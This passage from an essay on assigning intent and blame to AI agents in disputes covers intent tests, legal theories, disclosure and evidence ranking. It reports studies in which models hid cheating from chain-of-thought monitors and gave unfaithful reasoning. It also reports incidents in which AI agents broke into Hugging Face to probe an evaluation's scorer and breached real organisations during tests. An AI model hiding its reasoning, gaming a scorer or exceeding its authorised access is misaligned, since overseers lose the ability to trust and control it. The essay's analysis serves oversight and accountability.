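Neither outcome passes the test alone, because the agent would still open the file for the other. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would together remove the agent's reason to act, include only those needed to remove it, and count everything in the set as intended. Here the set contains the lot numbers and the prices. It excludes side effects, such as the visit's entry in the server log.

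Two further refinements deal with luck and error. If a spy sends false signals to steer submarines into a minefield, and one submarine never receives the signal but wanders in by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause its loss. The test also uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not kill him intentionally.

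### Changing the circumstances and watching the agent

Nobody can observe values like 5 and 4 directly in a real agent, but Ward and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes identify its intentions without them. This works if the agent always responds to changes in the way that best serves its goals, and changes course only when it strictly gains by doing so. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

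In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent always ran there, so it appeared to be after the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so the coin alone had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course in the same test.

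The retailer could run a similar test by giving a copy of its agent the same task and the same recall notice, but with the lot numbers attached. If the agent opened the supplier's file in 46 of 50 runs without the lot numbers and in 3 of 50 with them, that would be good evidence that it had opened the file to get them. If it still opened the file in 45 of 50 runs with the lot numbers attached, the supplier's suspicion about the prices would be much more plausible, though habit could also explain the result.

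The test can go wrong if the change does more than guarantee the outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated a French text that turned out to be instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence revealed what the text was, or made the model's safety training prevail over its helpfulness. Attaching a list of lot numbers could likewise alert the retailer's agent that someone was checking its behaviour, so a tester should supply the numbers in several different ways.

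### Inferring intent from conduct

Some legal scholars would also infer an agent's intent from its conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts have never observed intent directly, even in people. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes and attribute it to the people behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

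Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a similar approach to evidence. Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent deploys other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for copying, and the agents can't be defendants. Mukherjee and Chang would work out which developer, deployer or user was at fault by examining how the system pursued its goal in place of evidence of intent, its predictions in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of care.

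In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) score systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence, then average the scores. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the measure and that a system might simulate intentional behaviour during a test. The measure is more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system than for making a single ruling. A high score would show that the retailer's agent can pursue a goal persistently, but not which goal it was pursuing at 14:10.

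### Judging agents by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) think in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should avoid inquiring into an AI program's intent, because today's programs lack intentions in the human sense. Where a law requires intent, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise they would ask whether the people who designed and used it had taken reasonable care. In neither case would they hold the program itself responsible.

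Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law considers people's states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for making threats had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find his words threatening. Without this requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They add that a firm shouldn't be able to reduce its duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

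This is a good argument for not excusing firms whose agents cause harm, but it works less well for wrongs that depend on intent. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, cite deception and conduct meant to drive a competitor out of business as examples. A pricing agent that cuts prices will foreseeably take customers from competitors, so presuming that it intends foreseeable consequences could condemn ordinary competition. For pricing, an objective test can avoid this problem, such as whether the prices were below cost, but deception is harder to define without referring to intent.

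Ashton and Franklin also hold that intent does not require planning. They use the philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes its act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They argue that even a program that only reacts to its surroundings, in ways learned by trial and error, could meet this definition. Whether such a program has beliefs is open to dispute.

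Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", but both pairs would let a court treat software as if it had an intention without deciding whether it has a mind. They differ on how closely a court should examine what a particular agent was pursuing.

### Why circumstances still matter

Even if an adjudicator ignored the agent's intent, it would have to consider the recall, because reasonable conduct depends on the situation. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule of agency law that refers to what a reasonable person "in the agent's position" would infer. A reasonable purchasing agent might open the file eight minutes after receiving a fire warning, with no other list available, but it would not have that reason to open it on an ordinary afternoon.

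An agent's mistaken beliefs need not excuse it either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he never read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read it. An adjudicator could judge an agent the same way if it ignored a notice withdrawing its access.

They also offer a formula for blame that takes the cost of the alternatives into account:

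blame = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much less likely the harm would have been if the agent had chosen a given alternative, c is the extra cost of that alternative (or zero if it was less costly), and N sets how much costs matter. The agent's blame is the highest value across all available alternatives.

Suppose that phoning the supplier would certainly have kept the prices private, so d is 1. If N is 10 and the delay would have left dangerous heaters on sale, at a cost of 9, the agent's blame is 0.1. If the supplier would have answered at once, at a cost of only 1, the blame is 0.9. A single low-cost alternative is therefore enough to defeat a plea of necessity. But if N is 100, the blame is 0.91 even at a cost of 9. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much fire risk justifies reading a competitor's prices.

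### What a party's word can convey

The adjudicator must get these facts from others, who usually want a particular ruling. Economists call claims *cheap talk* when people lose nothing by making them and nobody can check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such claims can convey when the speaker and the listener want slightly different things.

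A version of their model fits a plea for leniency. An emergency's seriousness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the agent's side knows it. The adjudicator wants to grant leniency equal to the seriousness, but the agent's side wants 0.1 more. An exact report isn't credible, because the agent's side would always add 0.1. The agent's side can credibly say only "minor" or "serious", with the boundary at 0.3. The adjudicator grants 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious", the middle of each range. When the seriousness is exactly 0.3, the agent's side wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

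If the agent's side wants an outcome that exceeds the warranted one by b, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2b. The boundary reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or higher, nothing the agent's side says can convey information.

A party that wants a verdict of "permitted" no matter how minor the emergency was is in an even worse position. If a sentence about protecting customers won leniency, every retailer would include it, and the adjudicator would have to ignore it. This is why the bare claim of good purpose failed the earlier test.

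A claim is more credible if someone might check it. If a successful lie gains a retailer 5, but an auditor examines one case in five and fines liars 30, lying earns 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 on average, so the retailer does better by staying silent. This works only if the auditor has records to examine and a person or firm to penalise.

### When silence counts against a party

A party's failure to prove a claim is informative if the party could have proved it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show why a seller who can prove the quality of its goods will find it hard to withhold that proof.

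Suppose five retailers plead necessity, and their agents' task records support the plea with strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five withhold their records, the adjudicator assumes each has the average strength of 3. The retailers with 4 and 5 can do better by producing their records. The average among the remaining three is then 2, so the retailer with 3 produces its record too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the retailer with 2 does the same. Only the weakest record is still withheld, and the adjudicator can infer that its strength is 1.

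This argument assumes that parties can't forge the records, that producing them costs nothing and that everyone knows the records exist. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) relaxed the last assumption. If a retailer might have no record at all, one with a damaging record can withhold it and look the same as a retailer that has none. Requiring every agent to keep a task record would prevent this.

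The adjudicator must also be sceptical enough when a party withholds information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people were too generous in guessing what undisclosed information contained. An adjudicator should therefore ask directly for any record that ought to exist, and state what it will infer if the party doesn't produce that record. It should make an exception if the party has a good reason to withhold the record, such as protecting customers' personal data, in which case the party could show it to a neutral examiner.

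### True accounts with a slant

Parties will probably use language models to write their accounts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how writing for an institution with a goal affects a model's account. They wrote 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each contained a decision someone had to make, three facts that favoured the institution's goal and three that weighed against it. The model summarised the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once under instructions to serve the institution's goal, such as encouraging people to invest.

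Across 12 configurations, the models almost never left out facts. They included 99.6 percent of the unfavourable ones in the neutral summaries and 98.5 percent in the goal-directed ones. The order and tone changed much more. The chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by 0.20 towards the institution's goal, equivalent to one statement in five changing from neutral to favourable. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The shift in tone was significant in every configuration.

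Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. DeepSeek v4 had the largest overall distortion with reasoning, 0.114, compared with 0.064 without it. Giannouris and colleagues scored tone with a small model, Qwen3 8B, and checked its scores against human judgments on a sample.

Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios. This is encouraging, but those models were summarising a decision for the person who had to make it. A retailer's model defending its own conduct would have more reason to slant the account.

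An adjudicator would miss most of this if it only checked whether an account contains every material fact. It could require the parties to list events chronologically and attach the original records, and read those records before either party's account.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about an agent is more useful when a party can't easily shape it after a dispute begins. By that standard, the usual kinds of evidence rank roughly in this order:

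| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation records | Whether someone had allowed the act | The person who gave permission may have lacked the right to |
| Action logs | What the agent did, and when | Different aims can lead to the same actions |
| Behaviour in comparable cases | Which outcomes affect what the agent does | The cases may differ in more ways than one |
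| Reasoning written before the act | What the agent was working towards | It may omit what really drove the act |
| Explanations given afterwards | What a party claims, and what to check | The author knows which ruling it wants |

An adjudicator needs more than the top-ranked evidence. An authorisation record may settle whether the retailer's agent had permission, but it contains no information about why the agent used that permission. The adjudicator needs evidence from further down the table to establish the reason.

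Even a good log is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent it describes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household whose AI assistant spawns 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies work with agents from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The main agents later insist they stayed within the user's instructions, some of the others no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Each agent may have pursued a harmless goal, so one agent's intent may not explain much about why the group used the connection without permission. The paper proposes requiring a digital certificate that links each action to an entity with a human owner, which would at least identify who must answer for it.

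### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers have found that this reasoning is often incomplete, which limits its value as evidence of intent even though the model produces it before any dispute exists.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

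In these experiments, the models could use the hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, studied tasks so hard that a model had to work through them in writing. It was then much harder for the models to hide what they were doing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long, complicated plan, such as comparing forty lot numbers with a recall notice, than about a single quick choice, such as opening a file.

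Models' reasoning may also become less informative if courts rely on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. At first it often wrote that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing them. A developer whose customers lose cases because of their agents' reasoning would have a motive to train the agents not to write incriminating sentences, perhaps without fixing their conduct. Researchers have also found that models judging other models can be misled by the text they read.

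Reasoning that counts against the party offering it still deserves weight, as any admission does. If the retailer's agent wrote "check their prices while the file is open", that is strong evidence that it wanted the prices. If it wrote only about customer safety, the adjudicator should check whether the logs and the agent's behaviour in comparable cases support that explanation.

### False reasons and the burden of proof

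Human courts also have to judge respectable reasons that people give after they act. A reason that hides the real one is a *pretext*. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court reviewed a Georgia murder trial in which prosecutors had removed all four black people who remained eligible for the jury. They claimed they had removed one, a 34-year-old woman, partly because she was close in age to the teenage defendant, yet they had accepted eight white candidates under 36. In notes that the defence obtained years later, the prosecutors had marked the black candidates' names in green and put the woman on a list of "definite NO's". The Court rejected the prosecutors' explanations because the notes and the prosecutors' treatment of similar candidates contradicted them.

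An adjudicator can make the same comparison. If the retailer's agent opened the supplier's file every Tuesday, with or without a recall, the recall is a poor explanation for why it opened the file on March 3.

However, disproving a stated reason doesn't prove the opponent's theory. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that judges or jurors who disbelieve an employer's explanation may infer discrimination but don't have to. This caution matters even more when an AI agent explains itself, because a language model may generate a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its earlier act. A manager who gives a false reason, by contrast, probably knows the true one and is hiding it. If the retailer's staff repeat the agent's explanation after seeing logs that contradict it, they can't claim the same ignorance.

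The supplier's suspicion about the prices may also be correct without affecting the ruling. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a school board that refused to rehire a teacher partly because of his protected speech could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Similarly, the agent with two sufficient reasons would have opened the file for the lot numbers alone. The price-file rule exempts access that was necessary to prevent greater harm, and an added interest in the prices doesn't make the access less necessary. That interest would matter if the rule exempted only access that was solely for safety.

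The remaining question is who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a woman who had bought guns illegally said that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she refused. The Supreme Court held that she had to prove this, because duress would not contradict the prosecution's case that she knew she was breaking the law. It also noted that a party who has special knowledge of the facts is usually best placed to prove them. (The Model Penal Code treats duress like choice of evils and puts this burden on the prosecution.)

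In the price-file case, each party has special knowledge of a different issue. The retailer has the recall notice and the task record, so it should have to prove necessity. The supplier controls the server and its access records, so it should have to produce the entries for that file. Dividing the burden of proof this way would change the ruling on the bare account, which has been "forbidden" on the assumption that the retailer must prove both issues. If the supplier submitted only its complaint, the adjudicator should ask for those entries before ruling, and could rule for the retailer if the supplier refused.

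### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR examined their motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answer keys.

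This finding shouldn't change the ruling under a rule against unauthorised access, because curiosity about a scorer is neither permission nor an emergency. The finding could matter under a rule against cheating, since an agent that copies the answers plainly intends to cheat, while one that studies the scorer might be trying to cheat or to find out what the task requires. If it wanted that knowledge only to gain a score it hadn't earned, then under Ward and colleagues' definition it also intended to gain that score. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, so a finding about their main motive may not apply to every one of them.

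Judging the second incident depends more on what the agents believed. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration was a human mistake, which doesn't by itself establish what each model believed its targets were.

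If a model believed that a target was part of the exercise, it made a mistake of fact and did not intend to attack an outsider. The breach would still be unauthorised, because a tester's permission to attack a simulated company doesn't extend to a real one. If the model saw signs that the target was real and carried on, its conduct would resemble recklessness in a person. An adjudicator could look for such signs in the logs, then test whether the model stops when the signs are more obvious.

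Neither belief would excuse the people who set up the evaluation. Ayres and Balkin would judge those people by whether they took reasonable care to keep the models away from real systems, and a model's honest mistake might even count against them if their instructions had caused it.
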